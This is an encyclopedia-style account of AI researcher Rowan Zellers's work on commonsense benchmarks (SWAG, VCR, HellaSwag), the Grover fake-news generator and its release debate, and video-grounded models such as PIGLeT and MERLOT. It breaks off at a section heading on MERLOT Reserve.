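# Rowan Zellers: career and research, from commonsense benchmarks to real-time multimodal AI

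## Education and the commonsense benchmarks, up to 2019

Rowan Zellers is an artificial intelligence researcher who studies how machines can learn about the everyday world from text, images, video and sound. He did his PhD in computer science at the University of Washington from 2016 to 2022, where he built several widely used tests of machine common sense, the fake-news generator Grover, and a series of models that learn from video. He then worked at OpenAI, where he contributed to GPT-4 and GPT-4o. According to his website, he now works at Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, on real-time multimodal AI models, which take in language, vision and voice together.

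Zellers earned a B.S. in computer science and mathematics from Harvey Mudd College in California, according to the speaker biography for his February 2022 talk at the University of Chicago, *Grounding Language by Seeing, Hearing, and Interacting*. In his dissertation of the same title, Zellers (2022) thanks two undergraduate mentors, Jackie Dresch and Rob Drewell, and says he probably would not have found his way into research without them. He also thanks Louis-Philippe Morency, who supervised him over two summers and interested him in combining language with vision. Zellers, Morency, Amir Zadeh and Eli Pincus published an article on sentiment in video, which the computer science bibliography dblp lists under 2016 on its *Rowan Zellers* page. The article extended sentiment analysis, the task of judging how positive or negative an opinion is, from text to filmed speakers, with a model of how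 gestures and words work together.

Zellers began his PhD in 2016 under Yejin Choi, who works on language, and Ali Farhadi, who works on computer vision. Both also had posts at the Allen Institute for AI (AI2), a nonprofit research institute in Seattle. Zellers had a looser tie to AI2. He was an intern there according to the Chicago biography, while in his dissertation he describes four years there "off and on" and thanks Oren Etzioni, then the institute's head, for his support. His early doctoral work included Neural Motifs (2018), a model that turns a picture into a graph of its objects and the relations between them, using patterns that recur across scenes.

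### Why common sense was hard to test

Most of Zellers's work up to 2019 concerned benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers that researchers use to compare AI systems. The systems were mainly language models, which are trained on text to predict what comes next and can therefore also write text. Zellers wanted to know whether these models could do commonsense reasoning, which means inferring what people take for granted about everyday situations, such as what is likely to happen next.

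In 2018 there were good reasons to doubt it. People rarely write down what everybody knows, so a program that learns from text has little to learn it from. Zellers gives the example of bumper cars, which are tiny and do not drive on roads. ConceptNet, a large database of everyday facts, recorded only that a bumper car is a type of vehicle. Readers also rely on such knowledge all the time. *How Reasonable are Common-Sense Reasoning Tasks* (2018) discusses a sentence in which a delivery truck passes a school bus because "it" was going fast. Any reader knows that "it" means the truck, although the grammar would allow either vehicle.

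Common sense, which the benchmarks were meant to test, also had no crisp definition. In a blog post about his job search, *Reflections on the CS academic and industry job markets (part 1)*, Zellers recalls that the department chair at Chicago objected that his talk had not defined it. Zellers conceded the point, added a definition to his slides, and described one of his main research problems as trying "to benchmark the hard-to-define". The objection has some merit because, without a definition, the main evidence that a test measures common sense is that people find it easy and programs do not, and a program may learn to answer correctly without common sense.

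Programs had already done so on earlier tests. When crowd workers write the wrong answers for a multiple-choice question, or the false statements for a true-or-false one, they fall into habits of length and wording that give away the answer, which researchers call annotation artifacts. In SNLI, a popular dataset, the task is to decide whether a second sentence follows from a first, contradicts it or does neither. A simple classifier (a program that sorts inputs into categories) scored 67.0% from the words of the second sentence alone, compared with 34.3% for always giving the most common answer.

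### Adversarial filtering and SWAG

In *SWAG*, Zellers, Bisk and colleagues (2018) proposed adversarial filtering as a remedy. This method builds a benchmark by repeatedly replacing the wrong answers that a trained classifier finds easy to spot. One question, for example, comes from a pair of captions for successive moments in a video. The prompt combines the first caption with the opening of the second, "On stage, a woman takes a seat at the piano. She". The right answer is the rest of the second caption, "nervously sets her fingers on the keys". A language model then writes 1,023 other endings, which tend to stay on topic while making little physical sense, as good wrong answers should.

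The filter first attaches a few of these generated endings to each prompt. It then splits the collection at random, 80% for training and 20% for testing, and trains a classifier on the training set to tell real endings from generated ones. The classifier scores how real each ending in the test set looks, and a generated ending counts as easy if it scores lower than the real one. The filter replaces two easy endings per prompt with unused ones that score higher, then repeats the process with a new random split and a new classifier. Over more than a hundred rounds, the classifier's accuracy fell from about 60% to nearly chance.

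The constant reshuffling has a purpose. Zellers and colleagues wanted a dataset on which the classifier would fail however one divided it into training and test questions. Formally, they wanted a high value of

I(D, f) = (1/N) Σᵢ L(fᵢ, (xᵢ, yᵢ)),

where D is a dataset of N items, fᵢ is the classifier after training on every item except the i-th, and L is its error on the item left out. Computing this directly for every possible choice of endings is hopeless, and the loop is a practical substitute.

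The classifier was deliberately shallow, combining four small networks that detected length, predictability, word choice and the order of common words. The aim was that style would no longer reveal the answer, leaving the meaning of the scene as the main clue. Crowd workers then compared the real ending with five generated endings that had passed the filter, and their judgments were used to remove generated endings that were gibberish or fitted too well. In the final three wrong answers to the piano question, the woman sits on a bench while her sister plays with a doll, smiles with someone as the music plays, or watches dancers from the crowd.

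SWAG appeared in August 2018 with 113,000 questions of four choices each. Five crowd workers voting together got 88.0% right. The best program got 59.2% by combining ESIM, a network for comparing two sentences, with ELMo, a set of word representations learned from a large body of text. The simple classifier that had managed 67.0% on SNLI got only 29.0% on SWAG, close to the 25% expected from guessing, so the filter had clearly removed many artifacts. But a model using ELMo still reached 43.6% when it saw only the endings, and Zellers and colleagues warned that subtle artifacts probably remained.

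The lead lasted two months, until October 2018, when Google released BERT, a language model that learns by filling in missing words from the text on both sides. Its pretraining, the first, large-scale stage of training on broad data, used Wikipedia and books. *BERT* (2018) reports a gain of 27.1 percentage points over ESIM and ELMo on SWAG. A later review, also titled *BERT* (2021), lists its score as 86.3%, against 85.0% for a human expert. The expert was Zellers, who answered 100 questions, and the five workers voting together still scored slightly higher than BERT. Even so, a New York Times headline announced "finally, a machine that can finish your sentence".

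### Visual Commonsense Reasoning

A month after BERT, Zellers, Bisk, Farhadi and Choi released *From Recognition to Cognition* (2018), which introduced Visual Commonsense Reasoning (VCR), a benchmark of 290,000 questions about 110,000 film scenes. For each question, the model must choose one of four answers and then one of four rationales for the correct answer. One scene shows people at a table in a diner, and the question is why one of them is pointing at another. The correct answer is that he is telling the server who ordered the pancakes, and the correct rationale is that the server is bringing food and might not know whose order is whose. The model must get both right to score, so random guessing averages 6.25%.

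VCR takes its wrong answers from people instead of a language model. Its method, adversarial matching, reuses each correct answer three times as a wrong answer to some other question. Every answer is therefore right exactly a quarter of the time, and a program gains nothing by studying the answers on their own. The difficulty is to find answers that suit another question without accidentally being true of it. For a question qᵢ with correct answer rᵢ, the method gives each candidate rⱼ the weight

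log P_rel(qᵢ, rⱼ) + λ log(1 − P_sim(rᵢ, rⱼ)),

and then pairs questions with candidates so that the total weight is as large as possible. P_rel is a model's estimate of how relevant the candidate is to the question, and P_sim its estimate of how close the candidate comes to the correct answer. Raising λ pushes the wrong answers further from the right one and makes the test easier for people. Zellers and colleagues tried several settings on crowd workers and kept one at which people scored above 90%.

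This avoided giveaways far better than filtering did. BERT scored 27.7%, barely above chance, when shown the four answers without the question or the image. When VCR came out, people got both answer and rationale right 85.0% of the time. The best model, R2C, which the team built for VCR, scored 44.0%. BERT scored 35.0% when given the questions and answers without the picture, so a fair part of R2C's score may owe little to vision. Models took much longer to close the gap with people on VCR than on SWAG. One of Zellers' own video models had the best results in early 2022, and the textbook *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023) still described VCR as far from solved.

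### HellaSwag

BERT's result on SWAG meant that either a model had acquired something like human common sense within two months, or the test was faulty. To find out which, Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019), in *HellaSwag*, trained and tested BERT on altered versions of SWAG. Accuracy fell from 86.7% to 74.8% when they removed the prompt and left only the four endings, and to 77.0% when they kept the prompt but shuffled the words within each ending. With no prompt and shuffled endings, it was still 60.4%, better than the best program of the previous summer had done on the intact questions. BERT had learned to recognize machine-written text rather than work out what happens next, since it could pick the right ending from four jumbles of words without knowing what came before.

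Zellers and colleagues traced SWAG's weakness to the older and weaker language model that had written its wrong endings. When they filtered that model's output again, this time with BERT as the classifier, BERT's accuracy never dropped below about 75% because the generated endings were too easy to detect. When OpenAI's first GPT model wrote the endings, BERT's accuracy fell below 30%.

HellaSwag is a rebuilt version of SWAG, using GPT to write the wrong endings and BERT to filter them. Of its 70,000 questions, 25,000 come from video captions and 45,000 from WikiHow, a website of how-to articles. When endings were one sentence long, GPT had little room for error and people struggled to spot the fakes. With three sentences, even BERT could catch many of them. Two sentences fell in what the team called a Goldilocks zone, where fakes that people find absurd can still fool a model. The shorter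 video captions needed more repair. People initially got only 60% of those questions right, and crowd workers removed plausible fakes over several rounds to raise the figure to 94%.

On the finished benchmark, people scored 95.6% and the largest version of BERT scored 47.3%. When asked what a man does after explaining how to sharpen a knife on a stone, BERT wrongly answered, with complete confidence, that he smooths the stone with the knife.

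One could object that BERT was bound to do badly on a test built to defeat it. Zellers and colleagues' partial answer was that every other model did badly too. ESIM with ELMo scored 33.3%, compared with 59% on SWAG, and BERT still scored highest even though it was the filter. But another of their experiments supports the objection. When they filtered the WikiHow questions with the smaller version of BERT, the larger version, which has three times as many parameters, scored 63%. Much of the difficulty therefore came from the match between the filter and the model being tested, and one would expect it to fade as models outgrew the filter.

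The team expected models to beat HellaSwag eventually. They proposed that whenever models beat a benchmark, researchers should build another in the same format, using the best generator and classifier of the day. The task itself, and not just one dataset, would count as solved only when that became impossible. Extrapolating from the results of existing models, the team estimated that reaching human performance would take about 10⁹ hours of pretraining on a single graphics card of the time, or more than 100,000 years, unless algorithms or computers improved.

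Zellers continued this line of work by joining Bisk on PIQA, a benchmark of practical physical questions such as whether to apply eyeshadow with a cotton swab or a toothpick. He also helped develop AFLite, a 2020 extension of adversarial filtering that removes giveaways from existing datasets, including the image collection ImageNet.

### HellaSwag since 2019

Models came within 0.3 points of the human score on HellaSwag in about four years, when OpenAI reported 95.3% for GPT-4 in 2023. The benchmark could then show almost no difference between the strongest models, but it was still heavily used for smaller ones. It was part of the first Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking run by the company Hugging Face, which thousands of people consulted when choosing a model.

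Later checks of HellaSwag's questions cast doubt on those rankings. Edwin Chen checked a sample of 300 questions in 2023 and estimated that 36% contained errors. *What the HellaSwag?* (Chizhov, Nee and colleagues, 2025) used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet to label faults in all 10,042 questions of the validation set, the part that most people use for testing. The model marked almost 40% of the prompts as ungrammatical, including nearly all of those from video captions, and marked 21.1% of the questions as having a second answer as good as the official one.

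I̶t̶ 

is hard to square that last figure with the human scores. If one question in five really had two equally good answers, five crowd workers voting together should not have agreed with the official answer 95.6% of the time. Claude probably flagged too many. Chizhov and colleagues also blame the bad grammar of the video prompts on GPT, but GPT wrote only the wrong endings, and the prompts came from existing captions.

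Their main experiment does not depend on Claude's labels. They removed the prompt, as the HellaSwag team had done with SWAG, and compared each model's choices with and without it. On average, 68% of choices stayed the same, and replacing the prompt with "Lorem ipsum" filler gave similar results. Since wrong choices persisted as well as right ones, they argue that memorized answers cannot be the main explanation. They conclude that HellaSwag does not accurately measure commonsense reasoning and that nobody should use it in its current state.

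The first half of that conclusion is stronger than the second. When the 32-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model chose among all four endings, it got 92% right with the prompt and about 70% without it. The prompt therefore turned a wrong answer into a right one for roughly a quarter of the questions, and those questions do seem to test whether a model can connect one event to the next. But a model can score 70% without that ability. There was already evidence of this problem in 2019, when BERT got 46.7% on HellaSwag's validation questions with the prompt and 41.4% without it.

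Chizhov and colleagues offer GoldenSwag, the 1,525 questions that passed their checks, as a replacement. Small models score below chance on it when they aren't shown the prompt, partly because the team had removed questions that most of their models could answer without it. In *HellaSwag-Pro*, Li, Li and colleagues instead wrote 11,200 cases in two languages, using seven kinds of variation on a question, to test whether models understand the situation or have memorized particular wordings.

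Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, still calls HellaSwag a "staple probe" of commonsense reasoning that resists shallow shortcuts. On his publications page, Zellers describes the benchmark much as he did in 2019, as a test on which even the best models struggle, and does not mention the criticism.

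## Grover and the argument for releasing a fake-news generator, 2019

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs, but withheld the full version's weights, the learned numbers that would let anyone run it. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), the company cited "concerns about malicious applications of the technology" and offered a much smaller model instead. OpenAI's report on the episode, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), lists fake news, impersonation by email and automated abuse on social media among the feared uses.

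The decision divided researchers. The Gradient, an online magazine about AI, published *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (2019) in February and the opposing *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* (2019) in March. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, took no side on the decision but criticized OpenAI for hinting at dangers without backing them up. Others doubted that secrecy would work. The day after the announcement, *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019) estimated that training such a model would cost about $50,000, or perhaps twice that with trial and error.

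OpenAI published GPT-2 in steps, releasing versions with 124 million parameters in February, 355 million in May, 774 million in August and the full 1.5 billion in November. In May, according to MIT Technology Review, the company began calling this a staged release.

That same month, Zellers and six colleagues at the University of Washington and AI2 presented Grover, a model as large as the one OpenAI was holding back. They had designed it to write fake news, and they argued for releasing it. In *Defending Against Neural Fake News* (Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues, 2019), they used Grover to study what they called neural fake news, false or propagandistic news articles written by a language model.

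### How Grover writes an article

The team used threat modeling, a method from computer security in which researchers work out what an attacker could do and then design defenses. They imagined a contest between an adversary and a verifier. The adversary wants false stories that look real and either spread widely or persuade readers. The verifier has unlimited real news but few examples of the adversary's work, much like a social media platform, which collects examples only when it catches and blocks an account.

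GPT-2 was a poor tool for this adversary because it simply continues whatever text it receives. A propagandist needs an article on a chosen subject, in the style of a chosen outlet, with a headline, a date and a byline. Grover therefore treats an article as five fields: the web domain, the date, the authors, the headline and the body. An ordinary language model gives a document x the probability

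p(x) = ∏ᵢ p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁),

which multiplies together the probability of each word given all the words before it. Grover uses the same left-to-right method to model

p(domain, date, authors, headline, body).

A model that always saw the headline before the body could not write a headline to suit a finished article. Training on every possible order of the five fields would be inefficient, because there are 120. The team instead split each training article's fields at random into two sets, kept a standard order within each set, and trained Grover to predict one set and then the other. This leaves at most 32 arrangements and still teaches the model to write any field from the others. The team also dropped fields at random during training so that Grover could work from partial information.

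In the team's main example, a user supplies a domain, a date and the headline "Link Found Between Vaccines and Autism". Grover generates the body, then an author's name, and then a more realistic headline to replace the original.

The team built RealNews, a 120-gigabyte collection of articles from 5,000 news sites, taken from the public web archive Common Crawl. They trained Grover on articles from December 2016 to March 2019 and tested it on articles from April 2019. Grover has the same architecture as GPT-2 and comes in three sizes: Base (124 million parameters), Large (355 million) and Mega (1.5 billion). Training Mega took two weeks and cost about $25,000, on top of $10,000 for collecting the data.

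### How readers rated its propaganda

The team asked crowd workers to rate 400 articles. A quarter were real news from outlets such as Reuters and the Guardian, and a quarter were propaganda from sites such as Infowars and Natural News. The other half were Grover's versions of those articles, written from their headlines and other details. Three people scored each article from 1 to 3 on style, on whether the content made sense, and on overall trustworthiness.

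Grover's news scored lower than real news, but its propaganda scored higher than human-written propaganda. The average trustworthiness score was 2.42 for Grover's propaganda and 2.19 for the human-written versions, a statistically significant difference.

The workers had judged, however, whether an article read as if it came from a trustworthy source. A reviewer for NeurIPS 2019, the machine learning conference that accepted the paper, suspected that Grover had merely given propaganda the style of a reputable newspaper. In their reply, Zellers and colleagues agreed that the question put to the workers emphasized style, but added that readers had found the content of both kinds of propaganda equally sensible. They also said that Grover's training data excluded propaganda sites. This makes the reviewer's explanation more likely, because a model trained only on mainstream news will tend to write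 an Infowars story in the style of a newspaper. A more respectable style could still help propaganda spread, but the experiment did not test whether anyone believed the claims.

### Using Grover to detect Grover

The team then tested several models as detectors of machine-written text. It trained each one on 10,000 labeled articles, half by Grover and half by people, and then had it classify 8,000 new ones. To turn Grover itself into a detector, the team added a final layer that labels an article as human-written or machine-written. The other detectors were GPT-2, BERT with extra training on RealNews, and FastText, a simple program that classifies text by its words and short phrases. The table gives the percentage of articles each detector classified correctly, where guessing would score 50%.

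| Detector | Parameters | Articles by Grover-Mega | Articles by Grover-Large | Articles by Grover-Base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grover-Mega | 1.5 billion | 91.6 | 98.7 | 99.8 |
| Grover-Large | 355 million | 79.5 | 91.0 | 98.7 |
| GPT-2 | 355 million | 70.1 | 77.2 | 88.0 |
| BERT-Large | 340 million | 68.0 | 78.9 | 93.7 |
| Grover-Base | 124 million | 71.3 | 79.4 | 90.0 |
| GPT-2 | 124 million | 67.7 | 73.2 | 81.8 |
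| BERT-Base | 110 million | 67.2 | 75.0 | 82.0 |
| FastText | 11 million | 63.8 | 65.4 | 70.0 |

In the abstract, the team compared Grover's 92% with 73% for the best existing detectors. That comparison favors Grover because its largest version has more than four times as many parameters as any rival. Grover was the best detector at every size, but its lead on Mega's articles was 9 points among models of about 355 million parameters and less than 4 points among the smallest.

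Detection accuracy depended at least as much on the sizes of the generator and detector as on the choice of model. Grover was about 90% accurate when the two were the same size, above 98% when the detector was larger, and between 71% and 80% when the generator was larger.

Accuracy also depended on giving the detector examples from the generator it had to detect. With only 16 to 256 Grover-Mega articles to learn from, a detector did little better than chance. Adding articles by Grover-Large raised accuracy to about 78%, and accuracy approached 92% as Mega's share of the training set grew. In later experiments with more examples, the team reached 98%.

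Even 92% accuracy could produce mostly false alarms on a real platform, where machine-written articles may be rare. Suppose that 100 articles in 10,000 are machine-written and that the detector is right 92% of the time about both kinds. It would catch 92 of the 100 but also flag 792 articles by people, so nearly nine in ten of its alarms would be false. The team knew that errors would be harmful. On the project's web page, *Grover* (2019), they wrote that the model was "not a panacea" and that its performance might degrade in practice, and in the paper they called for people to stay involved in moderation decisions.

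### Why a generator can spot its own output

Zellers and colleagues traced Grover's success to a dilemma that affects every such generator. A language model is trained only on continuing text written by people, but when it generates an article it has to continue its own text, and each slightly odd word makes the next more likely to be odd. This problem is called exposure bias. The team found that text sampled freely from Grover became less like human writing as an article went on.

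The usual remedy is to stop the model from choosing unlikely words. The team used nucleus sampling, which at each step considers only the most probable words that together account for a share p of the total probability. But people sometimes use unlikely words, so a long article without any is suspicious. The chance that a person writes n words that all fall within the permitted set is roughly pⁿ. For p = 0.96, that is under 2% for 100 words and practically zero for 1,000.

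Generated text can therefore be detected whether or not the generator avoids unlikely words. Detection was hardest at intermediate settings, with p between about 0.94 and 0.98. Detecting that unlikely words are missing requires estimating which words the generator gave low probability, and a model similar to the generator can do this best. BERT estimates these probabilities differently, which would explain why it did worse.

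One reviewer replied that "it takes a thief to catch a thief" and that the result was to be expected. On this view, a GPT-2 trained on RealNews would be the best detector of its own articles, and the team had not tested the idea beyond Grover. Zellers and colleagues answered that they had also trained BERT on articles divided into fields, and that it still did worse than Grover. That does not answer the objection, since Grover had written all the articles in the test. A proper test would need a second news generator, to see whether each generator was best at detecting its own articles.

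OpenAI's results count against the general claim. Solaiman and colleagues trained a detector from RoBERTa, a relative of BERT that is not built to generate text. The detector recognized articles by the full GPT-2 about 95% of the time, and RoBERTa consistently beat GPT-2 models of the same size at spotting GPT-2's output. The researchers noted that this partly contradicted the Grover findings.

### Whether detection carries over

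A detector is much less useful if it works only on the generator it was trained against. Grover passed the easiest test of whether it could detect another generator's text. Zellers and colleagues told the reviewers that it identified GPT-2's news articles with 96% accuracy without having seen any examples of them.

Grover did much worse on articles that mixed human and machine text. In *The Limitations of Stylometry for Detecting Machine-Generated Fake News*, Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019) used GPT-2 to continue real New York Times stories. When GPT-2 had written a fifth of the text, Grover's accuracy without further training was 51%. After training on such examples, it reached 95%, even when GPT-2 had written only one sentence.

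Retraining the generator also made its text harder for Grover to detect. Three researchers at the Middlebury Institute, working with OpenAI, fine-tuned GPT-2 on extremist writing from four ideologies, and Grover missed most of the output. They still considered Grover useful because it almost never flagged human writing, so an account would be suspicious if even one or two percent of its posts were flagged. This holds only if Grover wrongly flags far fewer than one in a hundred human-written posts, which their sample was too small to establish.

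Detection can depend just as much on how the generator samples its words. Solaiman and colleagues trained a detector on GPT-2 text in which every word came from the 40 most likely options. It scored about 99% on more text of that kind and about 50% on text sampled without the restriction. A detector trained on text from nucleus sampling scored at least 94% on all three sampling methods they tried.

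These figures date from 2019 and concern generators with at most 1.5 billion parameters, so they are a poor guide to how well detectors work on current models. Solaiman and colleagues expected detection to get harder. Larger versions of GPT-2 were already more difficult to detect, and a perfect generator would produce text with the same statistics as human writing, so a detector could not tell the two apart. They expected platforms to rely more on other signals, such as how quickly an account writes and how many accounts share an internet address.

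### Whether style can reveal falsehood

The main objection to the paper at NeurIPS was that even a perfect detector of machine-written text would not be a detector of fake news. The summary of the reviews warned that the paper risked conflating "fake text" with "fake news". For example, an accurate report of a basketball game written by a program is fake text but not fake news.

In their reply, Zellers and colleagues promised clearer terms and reported that Grover could also tell real news from human-written propaganda with 98% accuracy. But a detector could achieve this by learning the style of propaganda sites, without checking facts. In the final paper, they acknowledged that their detectors relied mainly on patterns in the wording instead of evidence, and called for future detectors to use knowledge of the world.

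Schuster and colleagues tested whether Grover's detector could tell true text from false. They had Grover add answers to questions about CNN articles, sorted the answers by hand into true and false, and trained the detector on them. It was right 71% of the time, against 51% for always choosing the more common label. Part of its accuracy came from false answers being longer, and on short false answers accuracy fell to 62%. The same detector could tell Grover's answers from human ones 83% of the time. In a second test, they reversed the meaning of statements in New York Times articles by adding or removing words like "not". The detector scored 53% with two changes per article and 65% with ten.

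People tend to change how they write when they lie, but a language model writes true and false sentences in much the same style. If honest journalists also use AI to draft their articles, a detector that flags machine writing will flag them along with the propagandists. A volunteer who could check the CNN answers against outside sources judged them much better than the detector did, while a volunteer without those sources did slightly worse than the detector.

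### The case for release

Zellers explained the release in *Why We Released Grover*, published in The Gradient in July 2019. He argued that Grover could not yet do much harm, that serious attackers could easily build their own model, and that defenders needed access to the weights.

Zellers wrote that neither Grover nor GPT-2 could produce a full article of human quality. Propaganda also has to stay closely on message, so an attacker would need a lot of human labor to direct the model. This is in tension with the team's paper, which called the threats "real and dangerous", although Zellers thought the true danger lay in larger models to come. The limited evidence available supported him. OpenAI monitored public forums and found people discussing misuse of GPT-2 but no sign of them carrying it out, though it acknowledged that governments and sophisticated criminals would be harder to observe.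 Researchers at Cornell found that readers considered GPT-2's stories about as credible as real New York Times articles, but a person had first picked the best three or four of every 20.

Zellers's second premise was that Grover-Mega had cost only $35,000 to build, so a well-funded attacker would train something bigger instead of using his. Copying did prove easy. Within months, a student in Munich and a group at Brown University had each replicated GPT-2, and the Brown group published its version. But the premise also weakens the case for Grover as a defense, because Grover would have to detect text from larger generators. Zellers and colleagues wrote that it did this well "even when the generator is much larger", yet Grover-Base misjudged 29% of articles in the test with Mega's output. The premise also doesn't cover attackers who lack the money or skill to train a model. A free download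 helps these attackers most, and Solaiman and colleagues thought that withholding GPT-2 had mainly affected them.

The argument depends mostly on the third premise. Security researchers study attacks by reproducing them, and Zellers considered Grover-Mega the strongest available example of a fake-news attack. With further training, the same weights also became the best detector. He rejected the compromise of letting researchers query a model without seeing its weights, because it would either fail to stop misuse or hinder research on defenses. In the paper, the team warned that if generators stayed private, there would be "little recourse" against attacks.

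Solaiman and colleagues answered that release had benefits but that "releasing models enables misuse itself and defenses are not impenetrable". Their own work showed that a defender can do a good deal without the weights. In May 2019 OpenAI published samples from all four sizes of GPT-2 while withholding the two largest models, and samples are enough to train a detector like the one based on RoBERTa. Studying what happens when an attacker retrains the generator does require the weights, but the Middlebury researchers who did this got them through a private agreement. Zellers's argument is therefore a good one for giving the model to vetted researchers, and a weaker one for giving it to everybody.

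The team first released Grover much along those lines. In June 2019 they published the code and the weights of the two smaller models, and researchers could apply for Grover-Mega. More than 30 teams had received it by the time of Zellers's essay. Anyone could still generate articles with Grover in an online demo. *Testing The Limits of Grover The Neural Fake News Detector* (Fly, 2019) shows a sample in which Donald Trump tells a press conference that he is a robot.

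Zellers was not happy with the vetting, which took a lot of time. His team had also made up the rules on its own, so another group with a stronger model might choose quite different ones. He wanted the field to agree on norms, and suggested that reviewers study a smaller version of a risky model and then vote on whether to release the full one.

On September 17, 2019, the team dropped the application form and let anyone download Grover-Mega. Their reasons were that several months had passed, that other large language models were now public, and that the model was of little use to people outside the field. OpenAI released the full GPT-2 in November, saying it had seen minimal evidence of planned misuse.

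## Learning from video and sound, 2020 to 2022

After 2019 Zellers gradually turned from testing what models knew to building models that could learn about the world from more than text. He explains why in his dissertation. He argues that people interpret sentences and scenes through a mental model of how the world works, which they began building as children by using their senses and handling objects. He calls this understanding grounded. In his view, the best language and vision models of the day were ungrounded because they learned only from text or from pictures that came with text. His thesis is that machines should also learn language by seeing, hearing and interacting.

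Several researchers had recently gone further, arguing that a machine could not learn what words mean from any amount of text alone. Some of Zellers's own work suggested otherwise. In 2021 Gabriel Ilharco, Zellers and two colleagues found that the internal representations of text-only models partly resemble those of models trained on images, though Zellers describes the match as "far from perfect". Zellers also concedes in the dissertation that grounding, like common sense, is hard to define and test.

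Text models did much worse than people on two more benchmarks. *PIQA* (Bisk, Zellers and colleagues, 2019) consists of practical questions with two answer choices. The best model got 77.1% right, compared with 94.9% for people. In *TuringAdvice* (Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues, 2020), models wrote replies to real requests for advice from Reddit instead of choosing between answers. Crowd workers compared each reply with the top-rated human one, so a model that was equally helpful would win half the time. T5, a text model with 11 billion parameters, won 14.5% of the time after training on 600,000 pieces of advice. OpenAI's GPT-3, which had no such training, won 4%, and the second-best human replies won 41%.

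Low scores don't prove that text is the wrong thing to learn from. Bisk and colleagues themselves thought that models trained on enough web text might eventually outperform people on PIQA. Researchers still use the benchmark, including in *Equity with Efficiency* (2026), and *Global PIQA* (2025) extends the idea to more than 100 languages. To test his thesis more directly, Zellers had to build a model that learned another way and compare it with text models.

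### PIGLeT: learning by handling objects

In *PIGLeT*, Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2021) trained a model in THOR, a simulated home where a robot can slice an apple, heat a pan or throw a vase. The simulator describes each object by 42 attributes, such as its size, its temperature and whether it is broken. A program carried out household tasks in randomly varied ways, and the team collected 280,000 cases in which an action changed at least one object.

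One part of PIGLeT, the dynamics model, learns what actions do. It turns the attributes of two objects into vectors (lists of numbers) h₁ and h₂, turns the action into a vector hₐ, and computes

(h′₁, h′₂) = MLP(hₐ, h₁, h₂),

where MLP is a simple neural network and h′₁ and h′₂ represent the objects after the action. A decoder then converts these vectors back into attributes, and training corrects the model whenever they differ from what happened in the simulator. The network handles both objects together because the effect on one often depends on the other. Turning on a faucet fills a cup only if the cup is underneath.

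The other part is a language model the size of the smallest GPT-2. It learns to turn a sentence such as "The robot throws the vase" into a vector that can replace hₐ. The dynamics model then predicts the result as before. Because the dynamics model has already learned what throwing does, the team needed only 500 examples with English descriptions to connect the words to the actions.

In the main test, a model received the state of the objects and a sentence describing an action, and had to predict every attribute of each object afterwards. PIGLeT got 81.1% of objects right, compared with 64.2% for the 11-billion-parameter version of T5, which is about 100 times larger. GPT-3 got 22.4%, which is worse than the 25.5% achieved by assuming that nothing changes.

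The comparison with T5 was also uneven because T5 trained on the 500 described examples but not on the 280,000 interactions. The result shows that simulated experience can make up for a much smaller model size, especially with unfamiliar words, but not that a simulator teaches more than a written record of the same events would. T5 scored 79.5% to PIGLeT's 83.8% on kinds of object that appeared in the 500 examples, but 59.1% to PIGLeT's 80.2% on kinds that did not. The team also retrained PIGLeT's language model without any sentences that mentioned the objects missing from those examples, which included mugs. PIGLeT still correctly predicted what would happen to a mug 80% of the time.

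PIGLeT was much weaker at describing what it predicted. On a scale from −1 to 1, raters gave its sentences 0.22 for faithfulness to what had happened, compared with 0.71 for sentences written by people. Its world was also small, with 125 kinds of object and 20 actions, and PIGLeT could learn little from it about how people behave.

### MERLOT: learning from six million videos

Videos cover far more of everyday life. *MERLOT* (Zellers, Lu and colleagues, 2021) used them to train a model in script knowledge, a 1970s term for knowing how familiar situations unfold. Anyone looking at the diner scene from VCR can tell that the customers came in and sat down earlier, and that the server will probably go back to the kitchen, but a caption like "people sitting at a table eating" leaves this out.

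The team started with 27 million YouTube videos. They dropped video game commentaries and any video that had no automatic English transcript, ran longer than 20 minutes, or had thumbnails showing few real objects. This left 6 million videos, which they cut into 180 million segments, each with one frame and up to 32 word pieces of speech. Automatic transcripts lack punctuation and contain mistakes, so the team trained Grover to clean them up. Using the raw transcripts instead lowered accuracy on VCR by 2.4 points.

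MERLOT trained on three tasks at once, none of which needed human labels.

Frame matching teaches the model to recognize what a frame shows. A text encoder reads the whole transcript and produces a vector for each segment, while an image encoder produces a vector for each frame. Training makes each frame's vector more similar to the vector of its own segment and less similar to those of the other segments in the batch. The text encoder reads the whole transcript because speakers often don't name what is on screen at that moment.

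In masked-word prediction, MERLOT recovers missing words from the surrounding speech and the video frames. The team corrupted about 20% of the words. People on video ramble, so choosing words at random often removes an "umm", or a name that comes up again seconds later. Half the time, the team instead chose from the words that the text encoder weighted most heavily. These tend to be words for visible things, which are harder to guess without looking at the frames.

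For temporal reordering, the team scrambled some of the frames in 40% of the training examples. MERLOT then had to predict which frame in each pair came first.

Some of the three tasks helped more than others. In short training runs, leaving out frame matching cut accuracy on VCR's first step, choosing the answer, from 75.2% to 57.5%, while leaving out reordering raised it slightly, to 75.5%. Reordering still let the team test MERLOT by giving it five captions that told a story and having it put the pictures in order. MERLOT ordered 84.5% of pairs correctly, against 78.7% for CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches each picture to a caption separately. In one mistake, MERLOT put two merry-go-round pictures next to each other when the real story had a barn in between, a reasonable order since such rides take a while.

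After full training, MERLOT chose the right answer to 80.6% of VCR questions and got both the answer and the rationale right on 65.1%. The best earlier model of its size, ERNIE-ViL, got both right on 62.1%, although a larger version of ERNIE-ViL scored higher than MERLOT, at 66.3%. MERLOT also set records on 12 video benchmarks.

When the team trained MERLOT's architecture on 3 million captioned pictures instead of videos, it chose the right VCR answer only 58.9% of the time. This comparison overstates the advantage of video, because the model went through the much smaller picture collection about 300 times, and the team suspected that it had overfitted. There is clearer evidence that variety helps. With the number of videos held equal, training on a mix of topics beat training on how-to videos by 6.5 points.

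### MERLOT Reserve: adding sound

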